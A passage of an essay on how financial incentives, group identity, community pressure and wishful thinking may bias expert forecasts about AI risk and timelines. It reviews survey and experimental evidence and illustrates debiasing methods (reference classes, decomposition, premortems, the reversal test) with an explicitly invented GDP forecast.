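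For outsiders, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half, he reports, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports similar but slightly lower figures for the previous year. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question, and 70% wanted more priority for safety research.

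Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics, but a combined figure can't show that academics worry as much as company staff. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reports that the 2023 medians were at least 5% in both academia and industry. Since 5% is a minimum, the median could still have been 5% in one group and 10% in the other. But the result does rule out the idea that only people with a commercial interest take the risk seriously.

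Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, as experts not backed by a major company. Bengio is an academic, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is an example of someone who left such a company.

Ball could reply that academics picked up the story from the industry, so their agreement isn't independent. His own article makes this harder to believe, because it traces the warnings back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking. Neither man was selling AI, so the story didn't start with the companies, though they may have spread it.

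The argument from dates is strongest for Dario Amodei, who was discussing the danger in 2013. Alexander adds that in 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. Alexander also notes that Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Anthropic's finances can't have caused beliefs that Amodei held before Anthropic existed. His beliefs probably influenced his decision to start the company, since someone who expects superintelligence has more reason to start an AI company than someone who thinks it is a fantasy.

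Those finances could still help sustain the belief. They could also affect a related belief, that a careful company should build the dangerous technology before a careless one does. Having worried about AI in 2013 doesn't show that building it is wise. Anthropic's existence depends far more on this second belief than on the first, so a critic looking for distortion would do better to examine the second.

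Some people who warned about AI gave up money or risked losing it. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Both men had a financial reason to stay quiet, so their warnings are better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a statement, which requires little sacrifice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, kept their jobs and shares, and a slowdown that applies to every company would hurt each company less than stopping alone.

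Giving up shares doesn't rule out the other incentives. Someone who resigns in protest may gain admiration from friends and a sense of having done something important. Those who resign are also a selected group. In companies with thousands of employees, a few dozen may leave in alarm even if most colleagues are calm, and Alexander doesn't count the people who left without worries.

Coxon adds, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the companies have been playing down the danger, the opposite of what the sales theory predicts. But this is one former employee's account of private conversations, and an outsider can't check it.

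Alexander's aside invites readers to discount LeCun's calm because he runs an AI company. Readers who do so should also discount Amodei's alarm, since Amodei runs a much larger one. LeCun also passes Alexander's own test of dates, because he stated his view before he founded the company. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", although he was working for Meta at the time.

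Alexander calls the corporate stories "clearly false", and he is right that they don't explain where the beliefs came from. His evidence is less relevant to how the companies use those beliefs now that they have shares to sell.

### What surveys show about employers

Many more researchers than executives have answered questions about AI, so surveys of researchers are a better test of whether an employer changes a person's views. In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. The share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That doesn't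 fit the idea that company staff are especially inclined to worry about extinction.

The 3% and Grace's results come from different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

Each survey also has critics who suspect the people behind it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran Grace's survey and treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complains that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace replies that her survey had the better response rate, 15% against 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put their own rate at 7.6%. Each side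 quotes the figure that favours its own survey, but both figures for the second survey are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started it and 4,260 gave usable answers.

Grace's funders included Open Philanthropy, which gives money to work on AI risk. She answers that such funding has been easy to find, and that much of it was used to pay respondents so that people without strong opinions would take part. A better answer, from her data, is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a figure that enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced.

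Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This finding fits three explanations equally well: worried people are more likely to study the risks, studying them distorts people's judgment, or people learn something true by studying them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 experts, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Worried readers will conclude that the calm experts haven't done the reading, while doubters will conclude that the reading makes people worry whether or not it is sound.

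*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts by profession. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, some of them technical staff at leading AI companies. Differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant. Selection and distortion would each make the industry group's forecasts differ from the others, so this result is evidence against a large effect from either, unless the two cancelled out.

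The panel forecast AI's progress and use, so the result is little evidence about fear of extinction. It also doesn't rule out bias among the heads of the companies, who expect much faster progress than the panel does. Open Philanthropy helped pay for this study too, although the findings fit poorly with the view that superintelligence will arrive soon. A reader could not have predicted either study's findings from its funder.

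Employers seem to matter more when the question is what companies should be allowed to do. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry researchers and 20% of the British public thought companies should be free to train AI on any public data. Academics were even more likely than the public to want creators' explicit permission. But the gap between industry and the public is small, and people who object to the practice may avoid working for companies that depend on it.

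### Critics whose work is threatened

Money can also influence people who own no shares in AI companies. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues in a Boston University research group argue that AI threatens the income and status of writers, artists and academics, and that many of them now accept weak arguments against it. Columnists and podcasters supply these arguments in return for attention, so people who need to condemn AI don't have to invent them. Kumar and colleagues also describe a subtler effect, in which critics give accurate but incomplete information. For example, critics warn that chatbots spread falsehoods without asking whether people would otherwise have read something worse.

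Their clearest example is the environment. By their figures, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes. They say both sides largely agree on such data, and critics present them misleadingly. They also point out that data centres existed for decades before anyone objected much, and that objections multiplied once people disliked AI for other reasons.

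The timing has an innocent explanation, since people have more reason to object to data centres when companies start building many more of them. The essay takes the forecast of rising electricity demand seriously, and a critic's motives are hardest to establish when the argument rests on that forecast. The essay also contains no measurement of whether people whose work is threatened reason worse than others. A researcher could test this by giving the same flawed argument about water use to illustrators and to surgeons with similar politics. If the illustrators missed the flaw more often than the surgeons, but were no worse at finding flaws in arguments about other subjects, the threat to their work would be a plausible cause.

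Kumar and colleagues say that the motive doesn't refute the arguments, and that the critics often know the institutions at risk better than anyone. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT with asking taxi drivers about Uber. The comparison discredits the academics less than it seems to, because New York's taxi drivers had good reason to dislike Uber. The price of a taxi licence there collapsed after it arrived.

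### Identity

In identity-protective cognition, people accept or dismiss evidence to stay in agreement with a group that matters to their identity. Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence that fits their existing beliefs. The two are hard to tell apart on an old question, because members of a group have usually adopted its view already. When a question is new, people have no belief to confirm, but they may quickly work out which answer suits their group.

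In 2009 Kahan and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, which most of their American participants knew little about. Participants who received no information had similar opinions whatever their cultural values. After reading a balanced account of risks and benefits, people who prized individual enterprise were more favourable, while people who prized equality and collective action were more worried. We would expect the same split over any new technology, including AI, if people form opinions that protect their identities. But someone who remembers how other industries hid their pollution may also have an honest reason to expect the worst from a new one.

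Kahan's best-known experiment, on what he called motivated numeracy, tested whether mathematical skill protects people from motivated reasoning. He and three colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, the rash improved in 223 and got worse in 75. Among those who didn't, it improved in 107 and got worse in 21. The cream did harm, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of the others, but a hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 decides that it works.

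Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased it. Skilled participants did much better than the rest on the skin cream question. On the gun question, they were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less skilled participants.

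Skilled people seemed to do the full calculation mainly when the first impression was unwelcome. This may be bias, but it may also be sensible checking. Someone with good reasons to think gun bans reduce crime should recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, and someone good at mathematics is more likely to find the mistake. Tappin and colleagues made the same objection to Kahan's earlier work on analytic thinking.

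Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In a 2023 paper, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. Readers therefore have little reason to treat a forecaster's mathematical skill as either a sign of motivated reasoning or a protection against it.

American parties had fought over guns for decades before this experiment. The identities that matter most in arguments about AI are narrower, such as being a safety person, a builder or a debunker of hype. An experiment on them could use a table about AI coding tools and vary whether the same numbers show that the tools helped people or slowed them down. To separate identity from prior belief, it would also have to vary which group had welcomed the finding. If a debunker checked the figures only when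 told that AI enthusiasts liked them, the numbers alone couldn't explain the extra care.

### Community

Friends can influence a forecast even if none of them wants a particular answer. Copying an informed friend's forecast is often sensible, but someone else who counts the copies as independent forecasts will overestimate the evidence for them.

If one researcher spends a year studying when AGI will arrive and concludes that it will be in 2035, and nine friends adopt that date, an outsider hears 2035 from ten people but has only one estimate. If individual estimates are typically wrong by ten years, averaging ten independent ones would typically cut the error to about three years, while averaging ten copies of one estimate would leave it at ten.

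Most groups fall somewhere between independence and copying, because their members have read the same reports and looked at the same charts. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, *n* people are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.8. With a thousand people and the same correlation, it is still just under 2. A long list of names is therefore weak evidence when everyone on it learned about the subject from the same few writers. This applies equally to a letter from worried researchers and to a chorus of columnists who all took their doubts from the same essay.

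A reader can check whether estimates are copies by asking people how they reached their numbers and by seeing whether others change their numbers after one influential person does.

Communities can also discourage disagreement. *What just happened?* describes the AI safety community's long unwillingness to criticise AI companies, and claims that people who accepted certain arguments for building AGI safely were committed "emotionally and strategically" to almost never objecting when others misused those arguments. Kumar and colleagues describe similar pressure on the other side, where an intellectual who breaks with the consensus against AI can expect a pile-on. In both cases dissenters may hide their doubts or leave, so an outsider can't tell whether the group agrees because dissenters changed their minds.

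Comparing people's signed answers with their anonymous ones would reveal doubts they hide in public, though not the views of those who had left the group. If members of a safety organisation gave a median forecast of 20% under their own names and 8% anonymously, fear of being penalised for dissent would be a likely reason.

### Hope, dread and the wish to matter

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that people who predicted that humans would escape death by uploading their minds into computers often put the date at around their own seventieth birthday. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation. In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the idea that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them.

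If the law is true, forecasts should vary with the forecaster's age. A 30-year-old should expect the technology in about 50 years, and a 60-year-old in about 20. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using 95 predictions of human-level AI from several decades. They found no sign that people chose dates near the end of their own life expectancy. Many predictors, whatever their age, chose a date about 15 to 25 years ahead.

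People who think a technology is 300 years away seldom write about it, so published predictions would tend to fall within the forecasters' lifetimes even if nobody hoped for anything. The Maes-Garreau law, that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes, also explains little when a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both expect AGI in 2032. A critic who applies the law to one ageing enthusiast is using a pattern that didn't appear in the data.

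Experiments give better evidence that wishes can affect predictions. In a 2011 study by the economist Guy Mayraz, participants looked at charts of past prices and predicted a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it was low. Everyone earned a bonus for accuracy, yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. Larger accuracy bonuses didn't reduce the difference, but it was smaller for charts that left less room for doubt. The experimenter assigned the roles, so selection can't explain the result. An investor who extends a curve of AI progress is doing something similar, but with far more at stake and a less certain trend.

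Jan Engelmann and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), found that fear makes most people less likely to see danger, not more. Their participants had to recognise visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. They were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the images were ambiguous. The bias disappeared when the patterns could lead only to monetary gains.

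This evidence suggests that fear of AI should make a typical person underestimate the danger. But people with anxiety disorders tend to overestimate the chance that bad things will happen to them. A critic who attributes someone's forecast of disaster to fear is therefore making a claim about that person's temperament, rarely with any evidence.

A forecast of disaster can also satisfy a wish. A mathematician with a good salary and the respect of her colleagues may still doubt that her work matters. Working to prevent human extinction could make her career matter to everyone who will ever live, but only if the risk is real. If it is negligible, she has wasted years. People drawn to AI safety sometimes notice this wish in themselves and become more sceptical. Their accounts are better evidence of a motive than an opponent's guess, because they know what they were hoping for. But people who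 have changed their minds also have a reason to describe their old view as biased.

The wish for an ordinary life can bias people just as strongly against forecasts of rapid change. A student halfway through a medical degree has plans that make sense only if the world of 2040 resembles the present one. Believing that AI is a fad protects those plans, and it also comforts a translator whose income depends on machines translating badly. A useful test would be to follow such people over time and see whether their opinions change with their circumstances. If a translator who had called the machines useless changed that opinion after moving to a secure job, with no new evidence about translation, the threat to the old job had probably influenced it.

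## Debiasing methods forecasters use on their own estimates

A forecaster usually knows better than outsiders what she wants to be true, and she can correct for it without having to prove anything to a critic. Most methods for doing so start from a number, so the first step is to write down her initial estimate and the date. Without that record, she can't see later which method changed the estimate, or notice if every correction went the way she hoped.

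### Base rates from several reference classes

A forecaster can compare her hunch with a base rate taken from a set of past cases, called a reference class.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this for AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were in 2020 and considered only how much effort researchers had already put in and how hard comparable projects had been. His figures therefore illustrate the method but aren't suitable as a forecast today.

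The simplest version of his model treats each year since 1956, when AI research began, as one attempt. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year has fallen to 1 in *N* + *n*, because repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard. The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is then

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

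By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI by then is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*, and interpreted one of them in several ways.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 12% |
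| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1 in 100 | at most 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative reading | 1 in 300 | 4% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, lowest defensible reading | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |

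The highest answer is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same reference class. Davidson listed 11 successes by scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed, and how far to correct for that is a matter of judgment. Laplace's rule, a textbook formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, gives an even higher answer, 20%. Davidson rejected it because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years.

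The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted growth in computing power instead of years, his central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. After weighing all the versions, he settled on about 8%, and thought other reasonable choices could give estimates from 1% to 18%.

The choice of reference class leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Someone who hopes for AGI soon can choose the record of successful scientific fields and count trials by computing power, while someone who hopes it is far away can choose technologies that transformed society, of which there have been hardly any. Both can defend their choice, and both end up with a number that looks more objective than their original hunch. In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a critic calls Davidson's method useless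 because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI would be. The reply is that this assumption matters little because the reference classes mostly determine the result. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also means that a biased choice of class would bias the result.

A forecaster can limit bias in her choice of reference classes by listing them, and how much weight each deserves, before she calculates what any of them implies. She should include at least one that her opponents would choose. If she drops a class after seeing the estimate it gives, she should consider whether she would have found the same fault in it if she had liked the estimate.

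### Breaking the question into parts

A forecaster's hunch about a large question tends to follow her general attitude to AI, but she may know much more about one part of the question, such as how long hospitals take to adopt new software. So the next step is to split the question into events that would all have to happen, and multiply their probabilities.

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of a series of events has to estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. She might give a 30% chance that most firms will reorganise around AI by 2032. If she assumes that AI can do most office work by then, the right figure may be 60%, and multiplying by 30% would count her doubt about AI's abilities twice.

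Long chains also magnify small errors. Seven steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 21%. If the forecaster was slightly too cautious and each step deserved 90%, the result should have been 48%. A doubter who keeps splitting the question can make almost any outcome look unlikely, even when each probability looks generous. A believer can make an outcome look likely by listing many separate routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works.

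One safeguard is to break down the opposite outcome as well. Suppose a forecaster lists the ways an event could happen and gets a total probability of 21%, then lists the ways it could fail to happen and gets 50%. The two figures should add up to 100%, so 29 percentage points are missing, and she has to find out which list is incomplete.

A forecaster should also check which steps are already complete. Davidson tested models in which AGI required several separate achievements. These models gave much lower probabilities than his simpler model for the early decades of research, but similar ones by 2036, because some of the achievements might already have been complete. A chain of steps from 2021 may include several that now have a probability of 100%.

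### Considering the opposite

Once the forecaster has a number and reasons for it, she can check whether she has treated the evidence evenly. Trying to be fair doesn't seem to help. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the experiment in which students rated studies of the death penalty higher when they liked the conclusions. This time they asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. They gave a third group neither instruction.

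The students who tried to be objective were about as biased as those given no instructions. They preferred the study that supported their view and said that reading both studies had strengthened it. The students who considered the opposite showed neither effect clearly. Lord and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment on how people test a first impression of someone's personality. The two experiments involved only 150 people.

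People who judge an unwelcome study harshly usually think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing to change. People also see bias in others more easily than in themselves. Considering the opposite gives them a specific comparison to make, and the result may surprise them. This fits Kunda's finding that wanting to be right helps only people who have a better method available.

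Merely knowing about biases fails for much the same reason. A forecaster who has read about confirmation bias still doesn't know which of her judgments it affected. Psychologists have generally had less success reducing bias by describing it than by teaching people a procedure or giving them repeated feedback.

Considering the opposite also helps reduce anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it. Someone who has just read a confident forecast of AGI by 2030 could list reasons why 2030 might be a poor starting point before choosing her own date.

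Considering the opposite can fail if the forecaster thinks up weak objections and enjoys refuting them. She can also forget that a date estimate may be too early or too late. If she expects AGI in 2034 and considers only why it might come later, the exercise will push her estimate later every time, whatever the evidence, so she needs to consider reasons for 2029 as well as for 2060.

### The premortem

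In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed completely and works out why. Collins describes the usual procedure, which comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, in *The premortem*. The leader announces the imaginary failure, each member writes down reasons for it alone, and the team then collects the reasons and strengthens the plan. Members write alone first because they might otherwise leave out reasons that would embarrass a colleague.

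Collins calls the research on premortems thin and shows that people have overstated it. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein later wrote that this exercise improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were good.

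Later studies have mostly measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports that 53 students lost more confidence in a cybersecurity plan after imagining its failure than after imagining its success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in a group made no clear difference, which is mildly encouraging for a forecaster who works alone.

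An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016 comes closer to testing accuracy. They asked teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan was based on a real project, so a panel could check their lists against what had gone wrong. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at finding the rare, serious problems that the real project had missed.

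*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But they also put more of the blame on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than other participants to improve their results. The paper covers four studies, in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or American football, or set themselves goals for their health or for solving anagrams.

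An AI forecaster who imagines that her forecast has failed might blame a war, a recession or a new law. These are possible, but blaming them doesn't test her own reasoning, and it gives her an excuse in advance. She could require at least half of the reasons she lists to be her own mistakes, such as trusting a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

None of these studies measured whether a premortem makes probability forecasts more accurate. Lower confidence helps only someone who was overconfident. A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. So it makes sense to write two premortems, one assuming the event happened and the other assuming it didn't. For someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 3% probability, the first is likely to be more useful.

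### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a method for finding status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of its examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60% preferred their own combination of price and reliability, and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable one. Of the other group, 58% preferred the less reliable service they were used to, and 6% preferred the reliable one.

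Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is for someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make the world worse. She considers decreasing it instead. If she thinks that would also be bad, she has to explain why the present level is about the best one. At most levels of most quantities, a small change in one direction or the other would be an improvement, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were already the best. If she can't explain the coincidence, Bostrom and Ord say we should suspect status quo bias.

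Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" uses human intelligence as its main example, but the test also works for the speed of AI progress. If someone believes that speeding it up would be reckless and that slowing it down would lead to deaths, they have to explain why the present speed, which depends on things like chip supplies and the mood of investors, is about right.

She may have a good answer, and Bostrom and Ord consider four: that evolution has already adjusted the quantity, that the change would be too expensive or disruptive, that its risks outweigh the gains, and that we have no duty to become different people even if those people would live better lives. Evolution hasn't adjusted the speed of AI research, but expense, disruption and risk are reasonable grounds for leaving it unchanged.

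To test the argument from costs, Bostrom and Ord add a second reversal. They imagine that a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence and that a permanent treatment restores it. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than before unless they do something about it. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep things as they were. In a version for AI, a chip shortage slows progress and governments make up the difference with research grants. When the shortage ends, progress will be faster than it was originally unless the grants are cancelled. If someone who opposed faster progress would leave the grants in place, they seem to have objected to the change more than to the higher speed, but if they would cancel the grants, they really do think that faster progress is worse.

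Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of possible settings is more likely to contain the best one. Many proposals about AI, such as a complete halt, would be very large changes. Like Galef's status quo test, the reversal test is about what would be good rather than what is likely, so it applies to a forecast's value judgments, such as whether fast progress would count as a disaster.

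### What the Good Judgment Project taught

The best evidence that training can improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Starting in 2011, it competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

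In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of two kinds of training or to none. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in a team. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees, keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100%, and avoid predicting too much change. In probability training, they learned to use reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extend trends with care, and watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

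Mellers and colleagues used an older form of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the formula given earlier, and the worst possible score is 2. Among people who worked alone in the first year, those without training averaged 0.44 for forecasts made in a question's first week, and those with probability training averaged 0.40. In the last week, the averages were 0.31 and 0.29. But in the first week of second-year questions, untrained team members did slightly better than trained ones, with 0.38 against 0.40.

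In 2016, Chang and colleagues extended the analysis to all four years of the tournament, in a study that *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* calls especially compelling. Less than an hour of probability training improved the average score of people who worked alone by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters which of the principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts made with reference classes tended to be more accurate, whereas the lessons on political science didn't seem to help. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and may have used reference classes on questions where good ones were easy to find.

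Starting from base rates can improve forecasts on average and still make some of them worse. In one case, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency for such a period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a deadly clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

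The tournament also wasn't designed to test motivated reasoning. Few of the volunteers are likely to have had a career at stake in questions such as whether Berlusconi would resign. The training reduced the errors of people who mostly wanted to be right, and it might do less for someone whose salary or friendships depend on the answer.

### From months to decades

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A forecast about AI in 2050 covers a period more than 80 times as long as the average question.

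Even within the tournament, the time left before a question closed mattered more than training. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.31 in a question's last week, much better than the 0.40 that trained people scored in the first week. If a few months make that much difference, we can't assume that an improvement of about 10% on short questions will hold for forecasts 25 years ahead. It might shrink to nothing, because there is so little useful evidence about the distant future for a better method to use.

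Waiting to find out is slow. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, notes that Tetlock's earlier study of expert predictions ran for almost 20 years.

Some of the training should carry over to long-range questions because it teaches consistency. For example, the probability of AGI by 2050 can't be lower than the probability of AGI by 2040. A forecaster's sense of how far to trust her own 70% estimates is less likely to carry over, because she learned it from quick feedback. The tournament is good evidence that these habits help with AI questions that close within about a year. They are still worth using for questions about the 2040s, but using them doesn't entitle a forecaster to claim that she is accurate.

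### Updates, reasons and scores

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports that among the tournament's 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts, those who revised their forecasts more often and spent longer on them tended to be more accurate. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Keen and well-informed people may revise more often, so revision may not have caused all of their accuracy. But failing to revise did cause some errors. When people said soon after a question opened that they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time.

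Most revisions should be small, and some are needed even when there is no news. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within four months and is equally likely at any time. If it hasn't happened, the chance falls to about 11% after two months and to about 5% when one month remains. A forecast left at 20% until the last week will have been too high for most of the period.

Forecasters who revise often risk overreacting to weak evidence. To guard against this, a forecaster can write down a likelihood ratio for the news before changing her number. If she thinks a new model's results are 1.2 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, a forecast of 20% should rise only to 23%.

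She should also write down her reasons at the time, so she can't improve them later, and note which answer she hopes for. After 60 questions, she can separate the events she wanted from those she didn't. Suppose she gave 30 welcome events an average of 60% and only 45% of them happened, while her forecasts of unwelcome events were about right. That would be weak evidence of wishful thinking, because chance alone can easily move a result based on 30 events by nine points.

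These methods are easier to use before a forecaster has taken a public side. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* raises the question of whether people should keep their political views private so that they can change them more easily. Little and Nunnari's experiment gives a reason to think they should, because arguing for a side affected people's opinions more when they knew their side before reading the evidence. A forecaster who plans to sign an open letter or write a column about AI should therefore settle on her probability first.

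Nobody can score a forecast while it is secret, but the forecaster could give a dated copy to a colleague and publish it later. People already known for a view can't make it private again, but they can still write down what a new result would mean before they see it.

### One question from hunch to final probability

This example applies the methods together to the question proposed earlier of whether American real GDP will grow by at least 6% in each of two consecutive years from 2027 to 2031. The growth figures are real, but the forecaster and all her probabilities are invented.

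She owns shares in AI companies, hopes for a boom, and writes down a hunch of 25%. She then chooses two reference classes and decides to weight them equally. The first is the 16 five-year periods from 1947 to 2026. Two of them contained a pair of such years, 1950–51 and 1965–66, which gives 12.5%. The second starts in 1967, because a doubter would say that the American workforce grew much faster in the earlier years. None of its 12 periods contained such a pair, and Laplace's rule turns 0 out of 12 into 1 in 14, or about 7%. The average is about 10%.

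These base rates don't include what she knows about AI, so she splits the question into steps. She puts a 60% chance on AI being able to do most office work by 2029. If it can, she puts a 35% chance on firms adopting it quickly enough to matter. If they do, she puts a 30% chance on growth reaching 6% for two years running, since slower parts of the economy, such as construction, may hold it back. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 6%. She adds 3 percentage points for other routes, such as a rebound from a deep recession, and reaches 9%.

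Next she considers the opposite. Her 35% relied heavily on a company's report that AI had halved the staff it needed. If the company had reported no savings, she would have said that one firm proves nothing. She therefore lowers the 35% to 25%, and her total falls to 7.5%.

Then she writes her two premortems. In the first, she imagines that the boom never came, and finds only mistakes she has already corrected. In the second, she imagines that it did come, and thinks of a route she had missed, in which AI speeds up the manufacture of robots and chips before office work changes much. She raises the figure for other routes from 3% to 4.5%, and her final estimate is 9%.

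| Stage | Estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | 25% | |
| Base rates | 10% | Such growth has been rare |
| Decomposition | 9% | She added evidence about AI and other routes |
| Considering the opposite | 7.5% | She gave less weight to a welcome report |
| Premortems | 9% | She found a route she had missed |
| Reversal test | 9% | Nothing, because the question isn't about what would be good |

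Most of the change came from the base rates. If she had disliked the result, she could have kept inventing routes until she was back at 25%, so it helps to decide beforehand to use each method once.

A doubter who starts at 1% can do the same. He uses the same base rate of 10%, but gives lower probabilities to fast adoption and to high growth, and ends at 4%. The two forecasters' estimates first differed by a factor of 25 and now differ by a factor of a little more than 2. They might both be wrong, since they relied on the same history. But they now know that they disagree mainly about how quickly firms will adopt AI, and can look for evidence on that.

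Neither has to wait until 2032 to revise. The answer will already be no if growth was below 6% in 2030 and no two consecutive years before then reached 6%.

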